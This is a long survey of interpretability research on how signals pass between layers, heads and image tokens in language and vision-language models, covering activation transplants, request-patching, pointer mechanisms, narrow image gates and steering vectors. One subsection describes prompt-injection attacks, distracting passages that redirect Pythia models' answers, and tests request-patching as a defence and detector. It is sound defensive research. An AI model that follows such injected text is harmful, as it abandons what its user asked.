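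Suppose the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). An experimenter transplants the signal along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds 2 to each of those units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had transplanted the third unit. The transplant has this effect because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second affects the output, even though the third unit, which is the real channel, stays at 1.

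Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that transplants along it change the output in the intended way. They transplanted signals between sentences with the two names in opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how often the answer switched and how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A loss of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

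| Signal transplanted | Loss of preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the mover heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

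The direction in the MLP looks illusory. It has a substantial effect although the whole MLP has none, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that nothing downstream can read is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test.

Merullo and colleagues replied by transplanting the signal in the inhibition channel, which removed 97.5% of the preference and switched 35% of the answers. Their baseline, transplanting the whole MLP, gave −8% and 0%. This comparison is weak because the MLP contributes little to the task. A large effect also can't rule out the illusion by itself, since illusory directions can have large effects.

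Other evidence counters the objection better. Merullo and colleagues found their directions by matching them to what the mover head reads, without training them to change the output. Makelov and colleagues concluded that their direction in the residual stream faithfully carries the position of the names, and found that the inhibition heads write to it. The two groups therefore largely agree about this signal.

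Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which is the real channel. Removing the unit's disconnected part reduced the output from 5 to 1.8, so this real channel would wrongly fail the test. Rescaling the remaining part to unit length restores the output to 5, but the same is true of the misleading direction. The three-unit network is too small for this test to separate the two, and the results from GPT-2 are more informative.

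Wu and colleagues also found that the position signal is spread over several heads. Directions trained on single heads in layer 8 switched 0% of the answers, those trained on heads 8.6 and 8.10 together switched fewer than 20%, and those trained on the layer's whole attention output switched about 48%. An experimenter can redirect a mover head by scaling one component far enough, but no single head's signal changed the answer at its natural strength.

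Training can exaggerate an effect even where the channel is real. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Methods that reward larger effects tend to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to aim for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. The trained direction's 140.7% in the table, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, is therefore not evidence that it isolates the signal more cleanly.

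### Information that is present but not used

Probes can also detect information that a network doesn't use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task for which they could calculate all the relevant information exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

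Probes of the residual stream could also recover how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure. Yet removing the corresponding subspaces hardly changed the model's accuracy. On the harder versions of the task, removing the subspace for the number of open brackets had no effect, although the probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67.

By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues stopped the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. Transplants from intact runs into corrupted ones supported this result, restoring no answers before the second layer's attention stage and all of them after it. The decisive step was routing information between positions, which a probe of the residual stream would not have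 identified.

However, further interventions on the queries and keys showed that the apparently unused subspaces help to compute where the second layer attends. The task may also exaggerate the contrast, since each answer depends on finding a single token. Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern in simple English sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, but blocking the one link reduced accuracy to chance in only three of four trained models.

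### Channels in other models

Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, a model about the same size, where a single component of head 6.6 carries most of the inhibition signal. They could not calculate query and key scores for models with rotary position encoding, which many newer models use. This encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text.

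*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) solved this by applying the rotation to the activations first, which leaves one fixed matrix per head to decompose. For a head that attends to a particular position, the method splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote along each singular direction, then removes the most important contributions until the attention disappears. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention.

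They applied the method to GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Most signals used a single direction, so narrow channels are not unique to GPT-2, but the signals were often hard to interpret. Another language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Size can't be the only reason for the decline, because the first two models are about equally large.

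Franco and colleagues also found that the same heads can receive different signals when the wording changes. In GPT-2 Small, the signals arriving at mover head 9.9 pointed in partly opposite directions depending on which name came first, as one would expect if a single direction encodes position by its sign. But the descriptions of the signals also differed. When the correct name came second, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and when it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In a multilingual model, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences shared many heads but used partly different signals. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a signal format learned from one kind of sentence applies to others.

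Some researchers start with the signal and then look for the heads that use it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first identified subspaces that affect how a model tracks what characters in a story believe. It then found that heads in the later layers use one of these subspaces through their queries to locate the answer and another through their values to retrieve it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models up to Llama-3.1 70B, found that many heads write to a shared subspace for concepts. This subspace is closer to a common store than to a private link between two heads. The same is true of the workspace vectors in Anthropic's Claude, which compose broadly with downstream weights.

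Even a signal with a clear route can be hard to change at a single head. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how a model reassembles a word split into several tokens. The signal travels almost entirely through the values at one position, and three heads carry most of it. Transplanting the output of the most important head closed 17% of the gap between failure and success, and transplanting the outputs of the other two together closed 7%. Transplanting all three closed 39%, well above the combined 24%, so testing the heads separately would have underestimated the channel's effect.

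## Requests passed from middle to late layers in language models

When several heads carry parts of one signal, an experimenter can transplant the whole residual stream at one token position instead of choosing between heads. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) did this in 18 open language models, from GPT-2 Small (125 million parameters) to Llama 2 70B. In almost every case, a middle layer at the last token represented what the question was asking for, and the late layers then looked up the answer in the text. The experiment tests a central claim of the interface argument, that a message keeps its meaning when it moves to an unrelated input.

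### A request applied to a context

A retrieval task asks for a particular piece of information about a given text. Variengien and Winsor call the text the context $C$, the question the request $R$, and the right answer $R(C)$. They represent each context as a small table. For a story about a veterinarian named Christopher in Valencia, the table lists "Valencia" as the city and "Christopher" as the main character. The request resembles a database query:

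SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role = City

Applied to this context, it returns "Valencia".

The ORION collection has 15 tasks in six domains: questions about stories, translation, factual recall, keeping track of quantities, repeated patterns and computer code. Within a task, every request has to make sense for every context, so that experimenters can combine them freely. For example, a task that asks for the capital of a country can't include a context about Muhammad Ali. Every answer is a single token, which makes it easy to see which request the model carried out.

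Variengien and Winsor used only the 106 combinations of model and task where the model answered more than 70% of prompts correctly.

### Moving a request into another story

In their main example, one prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city. Another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The normal answers are "London" and "Bob". The experiment has four steps:

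1. Run the London prompt and save the residual stream at the last token after a chosen layer.
2. Run the Paris prompt up to the same layer and replace the stream at its last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish. They now start from the London prompt's last token, but read every earlier position from the Paris prompt.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

The answer depends on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the results for questions about stories were:

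| Layer of the transplant | Answer in the example | What the transplant carried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The request for a city |
| After 27 | London | The finished answer |

The model can only answer "Paris" by combining the request from the London prompt with the story from the Paris prompt, because "Paris" does not appear in the London prompt and the Paris prompt does not contain a request for a city. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

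An early transplant has no effect because the last token has not yet received the request, and later layers can still fetch the original request from the question. A late transplant comes after the model has retrieved "London".

In Pythia-2.8B, the success rate jumped from zero to the model's normal accuracy between layers 14 and 15. The model probably interprets the question over several layers. It may build up the request at the question's own tokens and then copy it to the last token, in which case the jump would mark the request's arrival at the last token after the model had computed it elsewhere. In a LessWrong post about the work, Alexandre Variengien therefore describes the middle layer at the last token as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

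### Success rates and exceptions

Variengien and Winsor scored each transplant on a scale where 0 corresponds to answering a random question about the context and 1 to the model's usual probability of the correct answer. Request-patching scored at least 0.7 in 98 of the 106 combinations, and above 0.9 in 56. These scores come from the best layer for each combination, so someone working with a new model would first have to search for that layer. The exact choice mattered less on questions about stories, where transplants worked well over a range of layers between about 40% and 80% of the way through each model.

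Transplanting the request also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the request doesn't depend on the exact arrangement of the text.

The main exception was the repeated-pattern task, where a model sees pairs of random strings and has to complete one. The best layers came earlier than in other tasks, and request-patching seemed to be absent in larger models. Variengien and Winsor suggest that processing the request and retrieving the answer are both so simple in this task that large models do them in parallel, in overlapping layers, so no single layer would come after the first step and before the second.

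Llama 2 70B was also unusual because its best layers fell between 39 and 43, out of 80, for every task, including the repeated patterns. Falcon 40B, the closest model in size, had no such narrow band. The cause could be Llama's size or some detail of its architecture.

### A clean boundary between inconsistent parts

The boundary is much less clear at the level of attention heads and MLPs. Variengien and Winsor listed the components of Pythia-2.8B that contributed most directly to each answer. Two prompts shared only 18% of these components on average, while repeated measurements on the same prompt shared 83%. One attention head contributed to answers about the city only when the city was Valencia.

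This variation makes the channel more useful, because the experimenter doesn't need to know which components will use the message. An edit to the Valencia head would have no effect on a story set in Cusco, while a transplant at the last token works for both stories.

Another test compared request-patching with directly changing the attention heads that receive the request. The original prompts asked for the season, and the researchers wanted the model to name the main character instead. Request-patching raised the average probability of the character's name to 0.69. Forcing every attention head to attend to the story as it would if the question had asked for the name changed many more parts of the model but raised the probability only to 0.14. Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLPs could still detect the original question and counteracted the change.

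Request-patching also left the late layers in a nearly normal state. The attention heads that copy the answer attended to it 7% less than they did with a prompt that actually asked for the name, and their direct effect was 11% smaller. The patched request therefore seems to use the model's normal retrieval process.

### Reducing the effect of injected instructions

In a prompt injection, text inside a document makes a model do something other than what its user asked. Variengien and Winsor tested request-patching as a defence, using stories followed by a distracting passage and a question about the story's city. For Pythia-410M, the passage stated that the next story would take place in another city. For Pythia-12B, it repeated seven times, in Russian, that the story took place in another city.

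A person checked that the model correctly answered one prompt that contained no distraction. The researchers saved the residual stream at that prompt's last token, at the layer where request-patching worked best, and copied it into every unchecked prompt.

| Model | Distracting passage | Accuracy without transplant | Accuracy with transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | None | 97% | 100% |
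| Pythia-410M | Next story in another city | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-12B | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12B | Repeated Russian sentence | 15.5% | 97.5% |

Alexandre Variengien suggests that the model had treated the distraction as a request, so it searched for whatever followed the words "The next story is in" instead of the city in the story. In his explanation, the model recovered because the transplant restored the original request.

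The defence assumes that the attack changes the request and leaves the context intact. If an attacker inserted a false statement about where Bob lives, the late layers would still read it. The checked prompt must also contain the same question as the unchecked ones, which was easy to arrange here because every question was about the city. A general assistant would have to identify what each user wants and construct a safe prompt with the same request. The method has only produced one-token answers, and finding the best layer requires earlier experiments with known answers. Variengien and Winsor present it as a proof of concept and do not compare it with other defences.

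They also tried to detect injections by transplanting in both directions between a checked and an unchecked prompt, and flagged the unchecked prompt if either answer changed. For Pythia-12B, this caught 94% of prompts with the Russian passage and wrongly flagged 6% of prompts with no distraction. But the method was poor at detecting right answers that the model might have reached for the wrong reason. When the passage named the correct city, the method flagged only 36% of prompts, compared with 21% for a distraction that had no effect on the model.

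### Requests and pointers

After reading the question, a model could send the late layers either the request itself or a pointer to where the answer is. Request-patching does not always distinguish the two. In ORION's translation tasks, for example, every prompt uses the same article with different names filled in. The answer to a given request is always in the same place, so request-patching would give the same result whether the model sent the request or a pointer to that place.

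Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated several kinds of pointer in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their recipient prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After a transplant at the last token, the answer shows what the message contained:

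- "Jam" means it pointed to the second pair, where Ann appears in the donor.
- "Ale" means it contained Ann's name, which the model then looked up in the recipient.
- "Pie" means it pointed directly to the word "pie".

All three signals contribute. In a list of 20 pairs or groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. The positional signal was less precise there and often led to a neighbouring group, so the other two signals mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

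The model could also have answered "pie" because the transplant copied the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a donor whose answer, "cod", was missing from the recipient. When they transplanted at the layer they had been testing, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the transplant carried a pointer to something the recipient lacked. When they transplanted one layer later, the model answered "cod". Moving an intervention by one layer can therefore overwrite the answer instead of changing a pointer.

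The use of pointers is even clearer in a model that handles images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B rows of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. At layers 23 to 29, a transplant at the last token made the model read the panel at the donor's location. Transplants at that token transferred the request for a shape in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. The model had matched the shape to a panel at an earlier token, and the last token received only the result.

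In text, a much smaller change can sometimes move the request. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) transplanted only the queries of 79 attention heads in Llama-70B, fewer than 2% of the total. When they moved the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model chose the fruit in the new list. This worked in 86% of cases across object categories. The same heads also handled requests for people with a given profession, but failed almost completely on requests for rhyming words.

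The transplant had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model can then mark matching items as it reads them, so the last token only has to find the mark. Request-patching still worked with ORION's stories in this order, perhaps because the whole residual stream carries more information than the queries of these 79 heads. Transplanting only the queries is more precise, but it can fail when the word order changes.

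### Learned and hand-built subspaces

A question can also specify which version of the facts it is about. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts where a cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting. They transplanted parts of the last token's activation from a prompt that asked about the painting, and counted how often the answer switched to the painting's colour.

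The experiment compared transplants along random directions with transplants along a hand-built direction and within a learned subspace. The hand-built direction was the average activation for the alternative version minus the average for reality. The learned subspace came from distributed alignment search, the training method that Makelov and colleagues had used on GPT-2 Small. A subspace's rank is the number of independent directions it contains.

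| Part transplanted | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One hand-built direction | 58.3% |
| Learned subspace of rank 1 | 88.3% |
| Learned subspace of rank 2 | 96.7% |
| Learned subspace of rank 4 | 100% |

The exact tie in this run is a coincidence. Over three runs, the hand-built direction averaged 59% and random directions 56%. The random rate is so high because a transplant along almost any direction transfers some of the painting's colour. In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a single learned direction was enough to switch every answer.

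Steering along the hand-built direction did no better. It switched 48% of answers, while 20 random directions of the same length switched between 16% and 58%. In another comparison at a single layer, three random directions gave results from 2% to 57%. Testing only one random direction could therefore have made steering look either very effective or worse than chance.

The learned subspace has an advantage because it was trained to produce the same switch that the test measures. It might work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace illusion. Steele and colleagues therefore tested it on cases outside its training. A rank-8 subspace trained on hypothetical statements also controlled the model's answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. In Qwen2.5-3B it switched 81% to 85% of these answers, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces of the same rank. This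 is better evidence of a shared channel than the perfect score on the original task.

Their companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), distinguishes this channel from the one that carries the colour. Changing a subspace at the answer token changed the colour whether the question was about someone's belief or about reality. Changing a different subspace, at the token where the question selects a version, switched whether the model retrieved the believed or the real colour, without importing the donor's colour.

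An intervention can fully control one of a model's answers without fully controlling other answers that depend on the same information. In another experiment, the prompt contained a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change Qwen2.5-3B's answer about an object's colour did so every time, but never changed its answer about who should get the object. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the recipient always did so, and also changed the colour answer in 32% of cases.

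Some searches for a channel don't need training. Request-patching finds the right token and layer by trying them in turn, and it transplants the whole vector. Training is useful for isolating a few directions within that vector. The work on filter heads also used training to choose the set of heads, but it transplanted their original queries. If a difference of averages fails, the channel may still exist along directions that the averages miss.

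Another option is to learn subspaces from activations without training on any intervention. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotated the activation space and divided it into parts that were as independent as possible. They did this by making each activation lie close to its nearest neighbour within each part. In GPT-2 Small, they transplanted one subspace at a time to see whether the effect of a known signal was concentrated in a few of them. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean that one subspace has nearly all the effect, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random divisions.

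Huang and Hahn also found separate subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B for facts from the prompt and facts learned in training. One with 256 dimensions affected only the use of learned facts, and one with 64 affected only the use of facts from the prompt. Both are far wider than the rank-4 subspace that controlled the choice between reality and a painting. Their search started with parts of at least 32 dimensions, so it could not have isolated a subspace that narrow. The search was also not completely independent of interventions, because the reported GPT-2 score comes from the settings that performed best on the transplant tests.

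## The image token that carries vision to text

Request-patching worked at a single token because the model had already gathered the request there. Something similar happens with images in some vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that in two families of these models, Chameleon and Emu3, much of the information about an image reaches the text through one token, the marker that follows the image. In models with a different design, the same marker carries almost none of that information.

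### Two ways to join images and text

The more common design, which LLaVA uses, combines parts that developers first trained separately. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. A connector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors into the format that the language model expects. The language model processes them like ordinary tokens, along with the user's question.

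In the other design, one transformer is trained from scratch on both images and text. A tokenizer turns each image into codes from a fixed vocabulary, so the network can generate images by predicting the next code, just as it generates text by predicting the next word. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a current model that uses such codes, although it started from a text model rather than from scratch. A 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 32 × 32 grid of codes, or 1,024 tokens, between a start marker and an end marker. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct pixels, so nothing in its training connected the codes to words.

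In the models Serra and colleagues studied, the end-of-image marker is the same for every image, so anything it holds about a particular image must have come through attention. Each token can attend only to earlier positions, and the marker comes before the question, so it can hold at most a general description of the image, not the answer to a specific question.

### Two conditions for a gate

Serra and colleagues compared two sizes of Chameleon and a fine-tuned version of Emu3 with LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which are built on existing language models. In Chameleon, image and text activations stay nearly perpendicular at every depth, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In LLaVA, the similarity rises from about 0.2 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

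They reasoned that a gate between images and text has to meet two conditions: the text must attend to it strongly, and it must hold the image's meaning. To test the first, they showed the models 10,000 pictures of animals, each followed by "This animal is a", and measured how the text's attention was divided among the image's tokens. To test the second, they took each picture's activation at one position, found its 30 nearest neighbours among the other pictures' activations, and measured the share that came from the same kind of animal, which they call the neighbourhood overlap.

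Only the end-of-image marker in Chameleon and Emu3 met both conditions. In Chameleon-7B it received 40% to 50% of the attention in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15% in the second half of the network, and its overlap exceeded 0.4. The last token of the image itself received 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, but its overlap was close to zero. In Janus, the marker held plenty of meaning but received little attention. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens held the meaning throughout the network.

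### Blocking attention to the image

The two conditions identify a candidate, but they don't show that the model depends on it. Serra and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from attending to others. They set the attention weights from the text to the chosen image tokens to zero in every head. The image tokens are still present and can still attend to each other, so the intervention blocks the text's access to the chosen tokens without changing the information in them.

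Researchers do this in two slightly different ways. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting the first weight to zero after normalisation leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the first position before normalisation gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which also increases the weights on the other two positions.

Serra and colleagues blocked either the marker alone or all the other image tokens, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and the COCO and Flickr scores measure how well a caption matches human-written captions. The last column gives the neighbourhood overlap for animals at the model's output.

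| Model | Tokens the text cannot read | VQAv2 | COCO captions | Flickr captions | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | All other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
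| Emu3 | All other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA | None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA | All other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking one image token did more damage than blocking the roughly one thousand others. Blocking the others made no difference to recognising animals. LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U show the reverse pattern.

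Emu3 fits the description of a narrow gate less well. Blocking its marker roughly halved the caption scores but lowered the VQAv2 score less than blocking the other image tokens did. Serra and colleagues overlook this exception when they summarize the marker as mattering more in both models. A one-sentence caption needs only the main content, whereas answering a question about a detail may require more information.

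The last image token in Chameleon-7B also complicates the result. Blocking it alone lowered the scores to 0.42 on VQAv2, 0.32 on COCO and 0.20 on Flickr. This drop was about 80% of the drop from blocking all the image tokens, even though this token had seemed to hold almost no meaning. The overlap measure may have missed something that the text can use. The gate is narrower in the larger Chameleon-34B, where blocking the last image token lowered the scores by at most 0.02, while blocking the marker reduced both caption scores to 0.01.

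### Replacing one animal with another

Serra and colleagues then tested whether the marker could change how the model identifies an image. They chose ten pairs of animals, such as an alligator and a camel, with 100 pictures of each. They transplanted the marker's activation from a donor picture to a recipient picture, one layer at a time, and had the model complete "This animal is a". They counted a transplant as successful if the donor's animal became more probable than the recipient's.

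At the best layers, this happened in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA, the transplant had no measurable effect. The researchers also compared the full output probabilities with those for the donor picture, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, so the transplant reproduced most of the donor's output probabilities as well as its most likely animal.

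As with request-patching, transplants early in the network had little effect. Similarity rose sharply only after about 30% of the layers, when the marker had presumably collected its description from the image tokens.

This is a large effect for a change to one vector among more than a thousand. Late transplants in text may simply copy a finished answer, but this one can't, because the marker comes before the question and its activation can't depend on it. However, the questions were only about the kind of animal, so the experiment doesn't show whether an experimenter could change the animal while keeping its colour or the background. That would require finding a format within the vector.

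### Why only some models have a gate

Serra and colleagues propose three causes. First, training a model to generate both images and text may lead it to keep the two apart. Second, training from scratch may have the same effect, whereas a model that starts from a language model inherits activations already organised around text. Third, image codes that describe local appearance are far from the meaning of words, so some token has to connect the two.

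| Model | Generates images | Trained from scratch on both | Source of image tokens | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Codes for local appearance | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Codes for local appearance | Yes |
| Janus | Yes | No | Vision encoder | No |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | Codes that include features from a vision encoder | No |
| LLaVA | No | No | Vision encoder | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | Vision encoder | No |

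Janus and VILA-U show that generating images isn't enough. The comparison can't separate the other two causes, training from scratch and having codes for local appearance, because the same models have both. A model like Apertus 1.5, which adds such codes to an existing text model, would be a useful test.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) provides some independent support for the role of the encoder. It found that image tokens from a pretrained encoder are already organised by meaning before the language model's first layer, so information can pass directly from them to the text. In Chameleon and Emu3, the ordinary image tokens acquire some meaning in the early layers and gradually lose it after layer 10, while the marker keeps it.

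*PACE* (2026) compared how removing image tokens affects different models. With 25% of the tokens left, scores on the general benchmark MMBench fell by 11.9% for Qwen3-VL and 6.3% for InternVL3, which have encoders. Among three models without encoders, two lost 2.6% and 3.7%, and one improved by 1.4%. Individual image tokens seem to matter less without an encoder. But this doesn't show that those models have a gate, since each remaining token could still carry part of the visual information to the text.

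### Training a way around the gate

A gate is convenient for experimenters because they have only one vector to find and replace. It is also a weakness, because a small manipulation of that vector can change all the image information that reaches the text. Serra and colleagues therefore tried to spread the channel over more tokens.

They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the marker from the text, so the models had to pass visual information through other tokens to do well in training. For comparison, they ran the same fine-tuning with the marker visible. They then tested all the models with and without the marker blocked.

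After training with the marker hidden, the networks performed almost as well with it blocked as they did normally, on both captions and questions. Their normal performance stayed roughly constant. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between blocked and normal performance remained large. The networks could evidently use other routes, but their original training had not led them to do so.

This removes the dependence on one token. It should also make steering harder, because when many tokens carry the same content, an edit to one conflicts with the rest, as in LLaVA. However, Serra and colleagues measured task performance after this training but did not report new transplants. Text tokens might still use the marker when it is visible, and replacing it could then cause errors even though the model can do the task without it.

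### Routes in newer models

Most of the more recent studies cover models with vision encoders, where information crosses at many positions, though some positions matter more than others. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of image tokens carry nothing specific to the image. In LLaVA-1.5, Luo and colleagues found that three to five tokens per image have unusually long vectors, summarise the image's overall content, and receive about seven times as much attention as the others. The model did well on questions about the whole scene when given only these tokens, and its answers about details improved when they were removed. A model without a narrow gate can therefore still have summary tokens, but it doesn't depend on them alone.

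Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, traced two routes in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The last token can read the image tokens directly, or the question's tokens can read the image first and pass the result on. To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses, they kept the image tokens from one picture and transplanted the activations at the question's tokens from a run with another picture. The answer then followed one picture or the other:

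| Task | Pictures | Answer followed the question's tokens | Answer followed the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relate two objects | Photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Locate an object | Simple shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Locate an object | Photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The wording of the task matters too. When the prompt listed the possible answers, naming an object also depended on the question's tokens.

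The transplants show that the last token normally reads the image when the model names objects. Attention knockout alone would have missed this route, because blocking it did not reduce accuracy. The model had a backup, like those in text-only transformers. When Salazar and colleagues replaced a photograph with random noise but restored the question's activations from a run with the original, the model still named the right object in 82% of cases. The evidence for the gate in Chameleon is stronger because knockouts and transplants both identify the same token.

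Markers around images can also label each image's tokens as belonging together. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, studied prompts with several images in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision. This labeling happens because tokens within an image attend strongly to that image's marker, which adds a shared component to their activations. Removing or replacing the markers lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

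Lee and colleagues then multiplied the markers' activations by a constant greater than 1. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this roughly halved the attention from a third image to the first two, and accuracy on one test rose from 37.3% to 42.4%. But accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 25 of their 36 comparisons, so strengthening the markers evidently has much less effect than replacing a description.

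### Steering vectors shared by images and text

Changing many tokens in the same direction can still steer a distributed channel. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took directions from a text-only language model and added them to a vision-language model built on it. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a direction for the word "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's most likely colour changed to orange and then to red.

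They also tried to improve the model's answers about spatial relations, using a steering vector built from the difference in average activation between relevant words and other words in a small set of sentences. Adding it to the question's tokens raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy from 76.0% to 83.3%, a gain of 11 questions out of 150. Steering the image tokens instead gave 78.7%. This fits the finding that spatial relations tend to reach the answer through the question's tokens, though Salazar and colleagues studied different models.

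On five other datasets, the same method improved accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for a carefully chosen prompt. The gains varied widely. Accuracy at counting simple shapes rose from 59.8% to 94.0% in Idefics3-8B, but only from 66.5% to 68.5% on a harder dataset. The method was compared mainly with prompting rather than with random vectors of the same length, even though random vectors had sizeable effects in some of the text experiments.

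In models that generate both images and text, steering works in both directions. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They built vectors for eight concepts from 100 pairs of sentences or pictures that differ in one respect, such as a happy and a sad person. They added each vector to the tokens the model was generating, and another AI model judged whether the output had shifted as intended.

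They measured transfer by applying a vector made from one medium to the other, then dividing its success by that of a vector made from the second medium. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors were 84% as successful as image vectors on images, and image vectors were 74% as successful as text vectors on text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, probably because the image vectors were weak. Transfer also varied by concept. Size vectors worked well from text to images but poorly from images to text, and vectors for left and right mostly failed in both directions.

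Zeng and colleagues found in UniAR that these results can coexist with the separation of images and text seen in models like Chameleon. In the middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar for pictures and sentences, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with at most about 0.03 for random directions. Replacing an image's activation with one from text would therefore move it into the region occupied by text, while adding the difference between two text activations keeps it roughly where it was.

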